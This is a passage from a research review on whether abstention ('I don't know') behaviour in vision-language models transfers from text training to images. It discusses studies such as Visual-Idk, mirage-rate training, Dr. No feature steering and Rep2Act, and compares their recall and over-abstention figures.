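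The gap persists in newer models. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues tested 11 models on about 1,000 cultural concepts, such as the nadaswaram, a wind instrument played at weddings. Scores on factual questions dropped by about 8 to 28 points when a picture replaced the concept's name. GPT-5.2 had both the best scores and the largest drop, from 67.7 to 40.2, though that drop may be somewhat inflated because the team had discarded questions that GPT-5.2 could answer without the picture. Larger models didn't close the gap. Between the 4-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, the score for describing a concept from its name rose from 56 to 77, while the score for recognizing it in a picture rose only from 35 to 36.

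These drops include failures to recognize the concept, which Cohen and colleagues had excluded. But even when Nikandrou and colleagues edited models so that they could name a concept they had previously missed, the models mostly failed to connect the picture with the facts.

An example with invented numbers shows how this would affect R-Tuning. Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 facts when the question names the subject. When a picture replaces the name, the model recognizes the subject in 45 of those 60 cases and answers correctly in 35. Text-based R-Tuning marks 60 facts "sure" and 40 "unsure". If the model applies those labels to pictures, it answers 60 questions, gets 25 wrong and abstains on 40. Those 40 abstentions covered every question it would have got wrong in text, but they cover only 62 percent of the 65 it would get wrong with pictures.

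The example assumes that R-Tuning teaches the model whether to answer or abstain on each fact. A supporter of the general-skill view would reply that it teaches the model to check, while answering, whether it has retrieved the fact. Such a model could also abstain on some of the 25 pictured questions that it now gets wrong. If it abstained on 20 of them, it would answer 40 questions and get 35 right. Supporters of the two views therefore disagree about whether failing to retrieve a fact from a picture puts the backbone in the same state as never having learned it. Neither study of the gap measured abstention, so they show that text labels would often be wrong for pictures, but not that a model would follow those labels.

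### R-Tuning rebuilt for images

One way to avoid the mismatch is to test the model on pictures. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, using a dataset called Visual-Idk. They started from InfoSeek, a set of questions about images that require encyclopedic knowledge, and had a stronger VLM discard items with unclear photos or imprecise answers. The model they wanted to train then answered each remaining question ten times. A question counted as known if the model answered it correctly at least seven times, and as unknown otherwise.

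Each question then became a preference pair, with one reply to encourage and one to discourage. For a known question, the model should prefer the correct answer to "I don't know". For an unknown one, it should prefer "I don't know" to its own most confident wrong answer. The threshold builds in some over-abstention, because it trains the model to abstain on a question it gets right six times out of ten.

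Song and colleagues compared several ways of training on these pairs. Supervised tuning uses only the preferred replies. A method called ORPO adds a term that compares the preferred reply $y_w$ with the rejected reply $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{supervised}} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{p(y)}{1 - p(y)}$$

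Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the comparison. The added term shrinks as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO, an older method, makes a similar comparison but measures each reply's probability relative to the probability the supervised model gives it.

The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B when the prompt doesn't mention abstention. All figures are percentages of the 3,000 test questions, of which 60 percent were known and 40 percent unknown. The truthful rate is the sum of the first two columns.

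| Training | Right answers | Abstentions on unknown questions | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 1.8 | 47.6 |
| Supervised | 34.4 | 32.7 | 67.1 |
| DPO | 51.9 | 5.5 | 57.4 |
| ORPO | 45.9 | 14.1 | 60.0 |

Supervised tuning gives the best truthful rate, but the model loses a quarter of its right answers. Its abstention recall rises from 5 percent to about 82 percent (32.7 out of 40). ORPO keeps the right answers, but its recall is only about 35 percent. The truthful rate gives equal weight to a right answer and a justified abstention, though few users would value them equally.

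Some of the behaviour carried over to the school science questions in ScienceQA. The team first tested which of these questions the model knew, so they could check both whether it answered questions it didn't know and whether it abstained on ones it did. With a prompt that invited abstention, ORPO training raised recall from 52 to 71 percent, while correct answers fell from 30.3 to 28.1 percent of all questions. That is a reasonable trade, and it suggests that the model had learned more than which obscure landmarks to abstain on.

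The tests on blurred and medical images are much less informative, partly because they counted every abstention as correct and so can't show whether a model abstains too often. On blurry or obstructed photos taken by blind people, the supervised model abstained on 95.6 percent of the questions, but the untrained model abstained on about 84 percent when prompted to. On medical images, the best trained model abstained on 93.9 percent.

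Song and colleagues also measured the probability the model assigned to the words "I don't know", and concluded that it had learned its own limits. The average probability per token rose from about 45 to 53 percent on unknown questions, but also from about 41 to 47 percent on known ones. Most of the increase on unknown questions therefore reflects a greater tendency to abstain on any question.

Visual-Idk shows that labels made from pictures work, but not that they are necessary, because the study has no comparison model trained on text labels for the same facts. Song and colleagues also attribute wrong answers about clear photos to missing knowledge. In many cases the model may know the fact but fail to recognize what the photo shows, so the label "unknown" may cover both problems.

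### Hidden objects and misleading views

Evidence gaps in pictures also come in several kinds, and models handle some better than others. MM-AQA, a benchmark of picture and document questions by Madhusudhan and colleagues, makes answerable questions unanswerable in 22 ways. Some remove evidence, for instance by masking part of an image or hiding a page. Others degrade it with blur or altered figures, or add a caption that contradicts it. The models tended to abstain when evidence was absent and to try to reconcile it when it was degraded or contradictory, though they seldom abstained at all under ordinary instructions. This may be because a model can still take an answer from either a chart or the caption that contradicts it, but has nothing to answer from when the chart is masked.

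Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, found a similar split in computer-generated rooms, where they could control what the camera saw. In the occlusion scenes, a piece of furniture hid an object completely, so nobody could tell where it was or how big. In the perspective scenes, the camera moved close to one of two similar objects, making it look larger. Every question was multiple choice, with "Cannot determine" as an option. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose that option for 45 percent of the unanswerable occlusion questions but only 2.4 percent of the perspective ones.

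The researchers also asked the same questions in text alone. Adding the picture raised Gemini 3 Flash's recall from 14 to 44 percent for occlusion but lowered it from 42 to 6 percent for perspective. A picture that lacks the object helps the model detect that it is missing, but a misleading picture gives the model a false answer to report. A careful viewer can sometimes allow for distance, though, so abstaining isn't the only sensible response to a misleading view.

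Zhang, Wang and colleagues then ran the most direct test of the specific-training view. They trained one adapter for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on occlusion scenes, one on perspective scenes and one on both. An adapter is a small set of weights added to a model, here in its backbone. The table gives percentages on rooms that were not in the training data.

| Training | Occlusion: right answers | Occlusion: abstention recall | Perspective: right answers | Perspective: abstention recall |
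|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 41.0 | 59.6 | 42.9 |
| Occlusion | 67.2 | 39.3 | 55.3 | 38.5 |
| Perspective | 54.4 | 7.7 | 84.8 | 86.8 |
| Both | 70.3 | 62.8 | 88.8 | 76.9 |

Perspective training doubled recall on perspective questions but almost eliminated abstention on occlusion questions, which is worse than a failure to transfer. The adapter may have learned to answer every question about relative position, because both objects stay visible in the perspective scenes and such questions always have an answer there. It would then answer even when an object is hidden and it should abstain.

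The occlusion adapter is weaker evidence about transfer because it didn't learn to abstain even on occlusion questions, so it had no new skill to carry over. It also had only one pass over its data instead of two, and a learning rate less than a third as high. The adapter with both kinds of training complicates this view. Its recall on occlusion was 63 percent, compared with 39 percent for the adapter trained only on occlusion. Either the perspective examples helped it to abstain when an object was hidden, or it benefited from more training. The first explanation would fit the general-skill view, which predicts that varied examples help.

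### Blank and mismatched pictures

In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, the picture always showed the right room. A VLM can also receive a blank picture, or a picture of something else, and answer as though it showed what the question asks about. Researchers call this a mirage. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, attribute it to a hole in the training data, which is an argument for the specific-training view in mathematical form. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the picture and $A$ the answer. Compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores the picture. The difference between their average losses is

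$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ignores } V} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

The right-hand side is the information that the picture adds about the answer once the question is known. If the question already makes the answer easy to guess, the difference is small, and training only weakly favours a model that uses the picture. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched pictures, so the loss doesn't determine what the model should do with one. Text-only abstention training doesn't determine this either. But a model can behave well on inputs that its training never covered, so the argument identifies a risk without proving that transfer fails.

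Their remedy, support completion, adds the missing cases. Each training question appears four times: with its own picture, with a black image, with a wrong picture from the same field (another chest X-ray, say) and with a wrong picture from a different field. The model should answer the first and decline the other three. An earlier stage of the full method trains the projector to match questions with their pictures. Across 15 trained versions of ten models, the mirage rate fell from 45–88 percent to 3–18 percent.

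Ahmed and colleagues then trained the backbone's adapter on different subsets of the cases, which tests transfer between kinds of gap. The first three columns give the mirage rate for each kind of invalid picture, so lower is better. The last column gives over-abstention with valid pictures. The model is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and all figures are percentages.

| Training examples | Black image | Wrong picture, same field | Wrong picture, other field | Over-abstention |
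|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| Valid only | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Valid + black | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| Valid + wrong, same field | 62.4 | 25.4 | 5.0 | 10.8 |
| Valid + wrong, other field | 67.8 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| All four | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |
| Valid + unanswerable questions | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 0.4 |

The second row is the right baseline for the others, because training on valid pictures alone makes the model answer almost everything. Much of that effect may be a change in answering style, since just telling the original model to answer directly raised its overall mirage rate from 45 to 90 percent.

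Compared with that baseline, training on black images barely transferred to wrong pictures. A model can recognize a black image without comparing it with the question, so it probably learned only to do that. Training on wrong pictures from the same field transferred very well to wrong pictures from other fields (from 95.6 to 5.0 percent) and partly to black images. Transfer in the opposite direction was weaker. Training on the harder comparison seems to teach the easier one too, so a strong form of this view, that every kind of gap needs its own examples, can't be right.

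The last row comes closest to testing transfer from text. For this row, the researchers kept the wording of the abstentions but replaced the invalid pictures with unanswerable questions about valid pictures. The model learned to say "I can't answer" to some questions, but it still produced mirages for 77 percent of invalid pictures overall, compared with 96 percent for the baseline. Learning to reject unanswerable questions therefore helped only a little with invalid pictures. Two repetitions gave similar results. The training examples did include pictures, so this isn't a test of text-only training, but a text-trained model would have the same difficulty and even less help from its training.

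Support completion also reduced mirage in fields it had not trained on. The team removed each of ten fields, ranging from chest X-rays to scanned documents, from training in turn and tested the model on the missing one. The mirage rate was lower than the original model's in every field and averaged 9.0 percent, close to the 8.5 percent of the full method trained on all ten. On MMStar, an outside benchmark, the full method cut mirage from 38.0 to 5.2 percent without reducing accuracy. The adapter had never trained on blur, but its abstention rate rose from 22 to 75 percent as the researchers blurred valid pictures.

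However, over-abstention on the main test rose from 2.6 percent to an average of 14.8 percent over four training runs of the same model, with individual runs ranging from 3.5 to 25.0 percent. The runs with the fewest mirages had the most over-abstention, so some of the improvement again came from declining more often. The mirage rates are probably all too high, because the model that judged the replies counted more mirages than human annotators did.

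Song and colleagues, Zhang, Wang and colleagues and, in these partial-training tests, Ahmed and colleagues all placed the trainable weights in the backbone, so the encoder must have been passing on enough information to detect many of these gaps before the training began. That is encouraging for transfer from text, which also has to work through the backbone. But text training can't give the backbone practice with the states that a hidden object or the wrong X-ray produces in it.

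### Dr. No: steering abstention by its features

Dr. No, a method by Hasanov and colleagues, addresses the same question without retraining. It finds parts of a model's internal activity that are associated with abstaining and strengthens them while the model reads the prompt. If one signal governed all abstention, strengthening it should help regardless of the source of uncertainty.

The method depends on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. At a given layer, an activation $h$ becomes approximately

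$$h \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

where $b$ is a constant, each $d_j$ is a fixed direction and $a_j$ says how active that feature is. The dictionary for LLaVA-1.6, the VLM in the main experiments, has 32,768 features per layer, and most are zero for any one input.

First, the researchers collected 5,000 answerable picture questions and made 20,000 unanswerable ones from them by swapping in another picture, asking about an absent object, adding a false premise or removing the correct option from the list. They kept the unanswerable questions on which the model already abstained and the answerable ones it got right, then looked for features much more active in one group than in the other. The best feature separated the two groups with an AUROC of 99.8 percent, measured only on the data used to find it.

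Next, they added the directions of the top three abstention features, $\mathcal{A}$, and subtracted those of the top three answering features, $\mathcal{C}$:

$$h' = h + g\,\alpha\left(\sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}} \bar d_j - \sum_{j \in \mathcal{C}} \bar d_j\right)$$

Here $\bar d_j$ is the direction scaled to length one, and $\alpha$ sets the maximum strength. The gate $g$ runs from 0 to 1 and limits over-abstention by reducing the steering on questions that look answerable. It depends on $u$, the average activity of the abstention features at the end of the prompt:

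$$g = \sigma\left(\frac{u - \tau}{T}\right)$$

The researchers set $\tau$ halfway between the two groups' averages of $u$, and $T$ to a quarter of the distance between those averages. A typical unanswerable question therefore gives $\sigma(2)$, or 88 percent of full strength, and a typical answerable one gives $\sigma(-2)$, or 12 percent. Because Dr. No amplifies a signal that is already present, it has little effect on kinds of gap that don't activate the chosen features.

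The results depended on the source of the gap. The first three rows below are for LLaVA, on a benchmark that pairs each solvable picture question with an unsolvable version. They give the percentage of pairs in which the model answered the solvable version correctly and abstained on the unsolvable one. The last two rows are for a different model, Qwen3.5-2B, on text questions. They give the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable questions and abstention recall. The last column gives the best result from methods that withhold an answer when the model's confidence is low.

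| Source of the gap | No steering | Dr. No | Best confidence method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture: correct option missing | 24.6 | 30.2 | 41.3 |
| Picture: options don't fit the question | 37.2 | 45.5 | 49.4 |
| Picture: question doesn't fit the picture | 53.4 | 57.6 | 54.9 |
| Text: unsolvable mathematics | 71.1 | 77.6 | 76.1 |
| Text: facts missing from several passages | 61.1 | 59.9 | 61.1 |

Steering improved on the unsteered model in four of the five rows but beat the confidence methods in only two. Compared with those methods, it did worst when the correct option was missing, even though the search for features had included such cases. A model rarely notices that an option is missing, so few of those cases may have passed the filter. The features for text came from the SUM mathematics problems. They helped with other unsolvable mathematics but slightly worsened results on questions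 that require facts from several passages. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that abstention depends on "source-specific signals that respond differently to the same intervention".

That conclusion fits a moderate version of the view, in which sources overlap without being interchangeable. It does not show whether abstention transfers from text to pictures, because the picture features in these results came from LLaVA and the text features came from Qwen. A feature's number or direction in one model does not identify a matching feature in another. A fairly simple experiment could test transfer within Qwen3.5-2B, which accepts both pictures and text. Researchers could take the abstention features already found in it using mathematics problems and strengthen them while it processes a photograph. Hasanov and colleagues also tested Qwen on picture questions, but they report no test of this kind.

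## The view that models recognise the gap but do not act on it

Dr. No strengthens a signal that a model already has but often fails to act on. On a third view of abstention, the usual problem is that the model detects the gap but answers anyway. He and Chen (2026) argue this for images in *From Knowing to Abstaining*. If they are right, abstention learned in text is more likely to transfer, because the missing step is the decision to abstain, which text training could plausibly change.

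In this section, a model "recognises" the gap if it replies correctly when asked whether a question is answerable, or if its activations differ reliably between answerable and unanswerable questions. The term does not imply that the model is aware of anything.

### Answering directly and judging answerability

He and Chen tested eleven VLMs on 300 questions about photographs, half of them unanswerable. In one condition, the model received only the photograph and the question. In the other, it first had to reply yes or no when asked whether a viewer could reliably answer from the photograph alone. The table gives average percentages.

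| Models and prompt | Abstention recall | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Eight open models, answering directly | 11.4 | 0.0 |
| Eight open models, judging answerability | 78.0 | 22.8 |
| Three closed models, answering directly | 16.3 | 2.0 |
| Three closed models, judging answerability | 94.9 | 31.6 |

Asking about answerability made the models reject more answerable questions, but it raised recall much more. Recall minus over-abstention rose from 11 to 55 points for the open models and from 14 to 63 for the closed ones, so most of the change came from the models distinguishing unanswerable questions from answerable ones better. Over-abstention varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 99 percent of the unanswerable questions and 62 percent of the answerable ones, while GPT-5.4-mini rejected 89 and 10 percent.

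A sceptic could reply that the yes-or-no prompt creates the recognition it measures. A model might look for a blurred label or a hidden object only when prompted to, and so detect neither when it answers directly. Settling this requires examining the model's activations and using a benchmark whose wording doesn't reveal which questions are unanswerable.

### Cues in the benchmarks

He and Chen built their benchmark, VAD-R, from unedited photographs. A large Qwen model wrote questions about counts, attributes, positions and written text, and 30,386 of them passed a first check. They then trained a small classifier to predict answerability from the question alone, and kept roughly the third of questions whose labels it predicted worst. Another Qwen model compared the 4,066 remaining unanswerable candidates with their photographs and confirmed that 926 were unanswerable. He and Chen added an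 equal number of answerable questions. In most of the unanswerable questions, the relevant detail is too small or hidden. On the final test questions, a classifier given only the question and one given only the photograph are each right 48 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The same kind of classifier does much better on some older benchmarks. On MM-UPD, the set of paired solvable and unsolvable questions on which Hasanov and colleagues tested LLaVA, it reaches 90 percent without seeing a picture. It reaches 99.8 percent when the correct option was removed and 98.1 percent when the options don't fit the question. It falls to chance only when the question doesn't fit the picture. TUBench, a benchmark of questions about photos, tables, geometry and code, makes table questions unanswerable by blanking out cells, which leaves a cue in the picture. A classifier that sees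 only the table identifies 99.7 percent of these cases correctly.

These results don't prove that earlier scores are inflated. The classifier learned the cues from labelled examples, but there is no reason to expect an off-the-shelf VLM to treat a shorter list of options as a sign to abstain. LLaVA did worst on the questions with a missing option. Inflated scores are a greater risk in a study of transfer. If a question asks for a car's colour and every option is a number, no picture could make it answerable. A model trained on text could learn to abstain on such questions from the words alone, and its score on a picture benchmark would rise even though nothing had transferred to pictures. Such a study therefore needs a control that hides the picture.

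VAD-R is biased towards gaps that VLMs can detect. Its final check kept fewer than a quarter of the unanswerable candidates, those that a VLM, helped by a written explanation, confidently accepted as unanswerable. This selection suits a study of why models don't act on the gaps they detect, but it probably overstates how often they detect gaps in ordinary use. The VLM that did the checking, Qwen3.6-27B, was also one of the eleven models tested, and it judged answerability most accurately.

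### Reading answerability from the activations

To find out what a model registers before it replies, He and Chen recorded its activation $h$ at the last token of the prompt. At each layer, they averaged these activations over answerable training questions ($\mu_A$) and over unanswerable ones ($\mu_U$). The difference gives an answerability direction, and each new question $x$ gets a score along it:

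$$\hat d = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_U}{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_U \rVert}, \qquad z(x) = \frac{(h(x) - c)\cdot \hat d}{\sigma}$$

Here $c$ is the midpoint between the two averages and $\sigma$ is the typical size of the scores in training. A positive score puts the question on the answerable side.

The researchers computed the direction from prompts that asked for a judgement of answerability, then used it to score activations from prompts that only asked the question. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the AUROC was 90.01 percent, compared with 91.95 percent for activations from the judgement prompts. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figures were 93.98 and 94.51 percent. The activations just before the reply therefore separate answerable from unanswerable questions almost as well when the prompt doesn't mention answerability, which answers the sceptic fairly well. The 3-billion-parameter model nevertheless abstained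 on only 13.3 percent of the unanswerable test questions.

He and Chen suspect that ordinary training causes this, because it rewards substantive replies and so makes the model more likely to answer regardless of what its activations encode.

### Rep2Act

The proposed remedy, Rep2Act, requires the model to write a single letter, A for answerable or U for unanswerable, before its reasoning and reply. Three additions to the usual training loss support this step.

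- A small classifier reads the activations of the later layers and learns to predict the correct letter.
- A margin loss, $\max(0,\ \gamma - s\,(v_A - v_U))$, pushes the model's own scores for the two letters apart. Here $v_A$ and $v_U$ are those scores, $s$ is $+1$ for an answerable question and $-1$ for an unanswerable one, and $\gamma$ is the required lead.
- A contrastive loss makes the correct reply more likely after the correct letter than after the wrong one, so that the model doesn't write U and then answer.

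He and Chen trained the classifier and adapters in the backbone on 1,226 VAD-R questions and 3,406 questions from other sources. At test time, the program combines the classifier's probability for each letter with the model's own, inserts the letter that scores highest and lets the model continue.

The 3-billion-parameter model correctly chose between answering and abstaining on 86.33 percent of test questions, up from 56.67 percent. The larger model rose from 59.33 to 88.67 percent on the same measure. The smaller model's recall reached 86.0 percent, and its over-abstention was 13.3 percent.

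Further comparisons suggest the training mainly changed the decision. A simple classifier using the untrained small model's scores for its first output token already ranked the test questions with an AUROC of 90.7 percent, and Rep2Act's combined score reached only 93.0. After ordinary fine-tuning on detailed replies without the decision letter, the model made the right choice 77.7 percent of the time. The researchers also trained the model to move its internal answerability score towards its value under the judgement prompt. This version scored less than one point higher than one trained with the letter but without the extra losses.

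The results are much weaker on other benchmarks. The small model's share of correct choices rose from 53.3 to 56.8 percent on TUBench, and from 50.6 to 55.4 percent on UNK-VQA, a set of altered photo questions. With TUBench's own prompts, the model's average F1 score for spotting unanswerable questions rose from 29.6 to 53.3, slightly above GPT-4o's 52.2, but a model that always abstained would score about 65. The score rose most on the tables with blanked cells, from 19.0 to 62.2, and did not improve on ordinary photo questions.

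The readout also transferred poorly to other benchmarks. The first-token classifier's AUROC fell from 90.7 percent on VAD-R to 57.1 on TUBench and 55.6 on UNK-VQA, and Rep2Act's score did hardly better. The clear internal signal on VAD-R therefore isn't a general detector of unanswerable questions about images. TUBench includes geometry and screenshots of code, and a small model may fail to detect what is missing there.

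### Whether more abstention means more recognition

If models already recognise gaps, instructing them to abstain should make them do so much more often. *MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) provides 12,158 unanswerable questions for testing this. They are of four types: those that need context from outside the picture, those with a false premise, matters of opinion, and questions too vague to interpret. The benchmark includes only questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer. On average, 28 models declined 21.3 percent of them. Llama-3.2-90B-Vision declined most often, at 55.3 percent, but its explanations were rated lowest for soundness, an early sign that a model can abstain often without giving good reasons.

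In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) put 900 of these questions to three VLMs under four policies. One policy added no instruction. Each of the other three told the model to decline under one condition: the image lacked evidence, the request was harmful, or the request "should not be answered". A language model then sorted the replies by stated reason: missing evidence, safety, or none given. The table below gives the percentage of questions declined, with the percentage declined for missing evidence in brackets. In these results, the instruction came before the question.

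| Instruction | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 (8.6) | 26.6 (18.7) | 34.7 (24.4) |
| Decline if evidence is missing | 40.9 (31.7) | 65.4 (55.2) | 65.0 (55.8) |
| Decline if harmful | 27.1 (16.0) | 32.9 (19.3) | 33.1 (23.2) |
| Decline if it should not be answered | 55.3 (37.3) | 57.4 (40.8) | 56.2 (43.9) |

The last row fits the view well. Its instruction names no reason, yet the models mostly cited missing evidence. They almost never cited safety, even when the instruction was about harm, which is correct because the questions are harmless.

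In these models, the activations at each token depend only on what comes before it, so an instruction placed after the question can't change how the backbone has processed the picture and the question. With the evidence instruction placed there, Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 79.9 percent of the questions, up from 34.7 percent without it. The extra abstention must have drawn on information the backbone had already extracted, although the model may have worked out what that information implied only after reading the instruction. Moving the instruction after the question lowered abstention in both InternVL models by about 8 points. Across all models and instructions, changing the position switched 14 to 24 percent of the questions between answered and declined, a large share given that the evidence stayed the same.

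But none of this shows that the models identified what was missing. The labels record only the reason a model gives, and when every question on a test is unanswerable, "the image doesn't show this" is nearly always a safe answer.

Post-training can teach a model the words of abstention without teaching it to withhold the answer reliably. Suresh and colleagues compared versions of each model trained on 10,000 examples. Without any instruction, supervised tuning raised the share of declined questions to between 88 and 95 percent, and ORPO raised it to between 84 and 94 percent. DPO had a large effect only on Qwen, and SimPO, a related preference method, had a small effect on every model. Many of the new replies both declined and answered, as in "The photo doesn't show who owns the boat, but it is probably a fisherman" (an invented example). These mixed replies made up as much as 31 percent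 of a model's replies after supervised tuning and 33 percent after ORPO.

None of the trained models declined any of 176 requests to describe a picture. This is some evidence against extreme over-abstention, but such a request is very different from a hard question whose answer can be found. The study can't show whether the models would decline those questions too, so their near-perfect abstention rates are not evidence that they recognise the gap almost every time.

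Suresh and colleagues also steered the untrained models. They subtracted the average activation on questions a model had answered from the average on questions it had declined, and added the result to the model's activations at run time. Abstention rose by 1 to 15 points, while a random direction of the same size had no clear positive effect. However, both groups of questions were unanswerable, so the direction captures what makes a model decline one unanswerable question and attempt another. That could be recognition of the gap or a habit tied to certain topics.

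### A readable signal may not control the reply

A researcher can read a property from a model's activations even if the model does not use it when it replies. An accurate readout is therefore not enough to show that the model could act on the signal, as this view requires.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three text models. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the difference between the average activations of two classes, such as true and false statements, and let $\Sigma$ describe how much activations vary within each class. They compared a whole family of directions:

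$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

With a small $\lambda$, the direction helps a probe to separate the classes by avoiding dimensions in which examples of the same class vary widely. With a very large $\lambda$, it becomes the plain difference of averages. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best $\lambda$ for steering was at least as large as the best $\lambda$ for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. This pattern was less clear for "unknown", the concept closest to abstention. He and Chen's answerability direction is a plain difference of averages, so it lies at the large-$\lambda$ end, which favours steering. Even so, training their model to shift its score along that direction hardly affected its choices.

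A signal may also be easiest to read at a layer where changing it has little effect on the output. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied emotion in three omni-modal models. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a probe transferred best from sound and pictures to text at the last layer, but adding a "joy" direction there had no more effect than adding a random one. Adding it at four earlier layers raised the measured probability of joy in the model's text by 0.55, which the paper describes as a 26-fold gap. However, that compares four layers with one, and adding the direction at a single middle layer raised the probability by only 0.15, with a margin of error that just includes zero. The finding still matters for abstention because He and Chen's clearest readout in the small model comes from layer 31 of 36, where it might reflect a judgement formed too late to change the reply.

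The evidence from text is more encouraging. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) looked for a direction in a model's activations that indicates when a passage lacks the answer to a question. They chose the candidate direction that most strongly made the model abstain, then used it as a detector. Adding it strongly enough produced abstention in 96 percent of cases, and removing it pushed the model to answer even when the passage was insufficient. On datasets that weren't used to find the direction, the detector's recall fell by 7.4 percent on average, compared with 30.2 percent for a trained classifier. However, the best cut-off between answerable and unanswerable questions varied across datasets. A model that has learned when to abstain on one kind of passage may therefore abstain too often or too rarely on another, even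 if the signal carries over.

Sadeghi and Becker's last experiment shows a limit of this view. They asked models the same factual questions several times and separated errors that were repeated from errors that changed between tries. Steering towards "unknown" raised abstention by 18 to 44 points on the changing errors but by only 2 to 5 points on the repeated ones. When a model is consistently wrong, it may have no internal sign of a gap to act on.

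### Whether the signal is the same for different visual errors

Easy transfer from text would also require models to use the same detection mechanism for different sources of uncertainty. *Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2025) examined detection of mistakes in reading text in images, such as taking a 50 mph sign for 60. Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost never said "I don't know" when instructed to do so if uncertain. However, probes on its activations distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an average accuracy of 75 percent, and the most informative layers were usually in the middle of the network.

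The researchers trained probes on one set of photographs and tested them on four new sources of uncertainty: masked text, added noise, questions about text that wasn't there, and replies that began with a phrase like "I'm not sure". Accuracy averaged 82.5 percent and was often higher than on the original photographs. The probes may have detected a signal shared by all these sources, but most answers about masked text are presumably wrong, so a probe that flagged too many answers would also score well. When Yao and colleagues tested the hidden-state probes on different datasets, accuracy for Qwen fell from 71–79 percent to 54–67 percent. Asking the model the same question several times and comparing the replies, which needs no training, did about as well or better on most of these tests.

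Their comparison included R-Tuning with images in the training data. It was right less than half the time in three of six combinations of model and dataset, which the researchers attribute to its sensitivity to the mix of sure and unsure examples. A probe could detect the models' errors from their activations, but training the models to say "I am unsure" did not reliably get them to express that information. This counts against the idea that abstention is easy to teach once the signal is there.

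Uncertainty caused by images may also be harder to detect than uncertainty caused by text. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) compares scores that estimate uncertainty from repeated replies. In a check that controlled for answer length in three models, the scores separated questions with textual problems from clean ones every time. For degraded images, the scores did not demonstrably improve on answer length alone in Gemma 4 12B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The scores measure uncertainty in the output rather than abstention, so the activations might still contain a signal that the scores miss.

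### The same failure in text reasoning

The gap between detecting and abstaining also appears in text. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five reasoning models unanswerable problems from the SUM mathematics dataset. The prompt explicitly allowed "I don't know", but the models abstained correctly on only 17 to 54 percent of the problems. Otherwise they invented the missing facts or repeated their reasoning until they reached the length limit, sometimes after writing that the problem lacked information.

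The researchers interrupted this reasoning at intervals and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular cases, the model said "I don't know" at least once, though this test is generous because the model had many chances to say it. When asked to explain why the problem was unanswerable, the models often did so correctly, but the request itself revealed that something was wrong. Probes trained on activations from the reasoning give firmer evidence. By the end of the reasoning, they could tell answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80 percent accuracy in most cases.

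Liu and colleagues then used a probe to monitor the reasoning and prompted the model to consider abstaining when the signal appeared. Abstention rose to between 61 and 78 percent, while accuracy on the answerable problems changed by between −2.5 and +0.7 points. One would expect this combination if the models had mostly failed to act on a gap they had detected.

### What the view predicts for transfer from text

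The parallel between text and pictures suggests that training on text alone could improve abstention on images. In a hypothetical example, a VLM detects 80 percent of the gaps in a set of photographs and abstains on 15 percent of those it detects. Its recall is then 12 percent, about the average for the open models on VAD-R. If training on text raised the abstention rate on detected gaps to 80 percent, recall on photographs would rise to 64 percent without any new pictures or any improvement in perception.

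This works only if the text training strengthens the response to a signal that pictures also produce. He and Chen showed that the signal survives a change of prompt, but they used the same pictures throughout, so they did not test whether text produces it too. Wang and colleagues found that text, sound and pictures partly share signals for emotion. Probes trained on sound or pictures correctly identified which of five emotions a text expressed about 56 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

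*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found that models could transcribe a passage from an image almost perfectly, but when the passage conflicted with what they had learned, they used it differently than when it was given as text. A model that has learned to check whether a written passage contains the answer could therefore do so less reliably when the passage is in a photograph, even if it can read every word.

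Measuring detection and behaviour separately would test this view against its rivals. Researchers could derive an answerability direction from text, check how well it separates answerable from unanswerable photographs, and then train the model to abstain using only text examples. If the view is right, the model should abstain on more of the unanswerable photographs, while the AUROC of the best readout of answerability on photographs stays about the same. The gains should be largest for gaps that the text direction picked out before training, and small for errors the model makes consistently. If the AUROC also rises, the text training has improved detection, which the view doesn't predict. If abstention rises equally on answerable and unanswerable photographs, the model has only become more likely to abstain overall.

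## Whether training on text alone changes behaviour on images, video and sound

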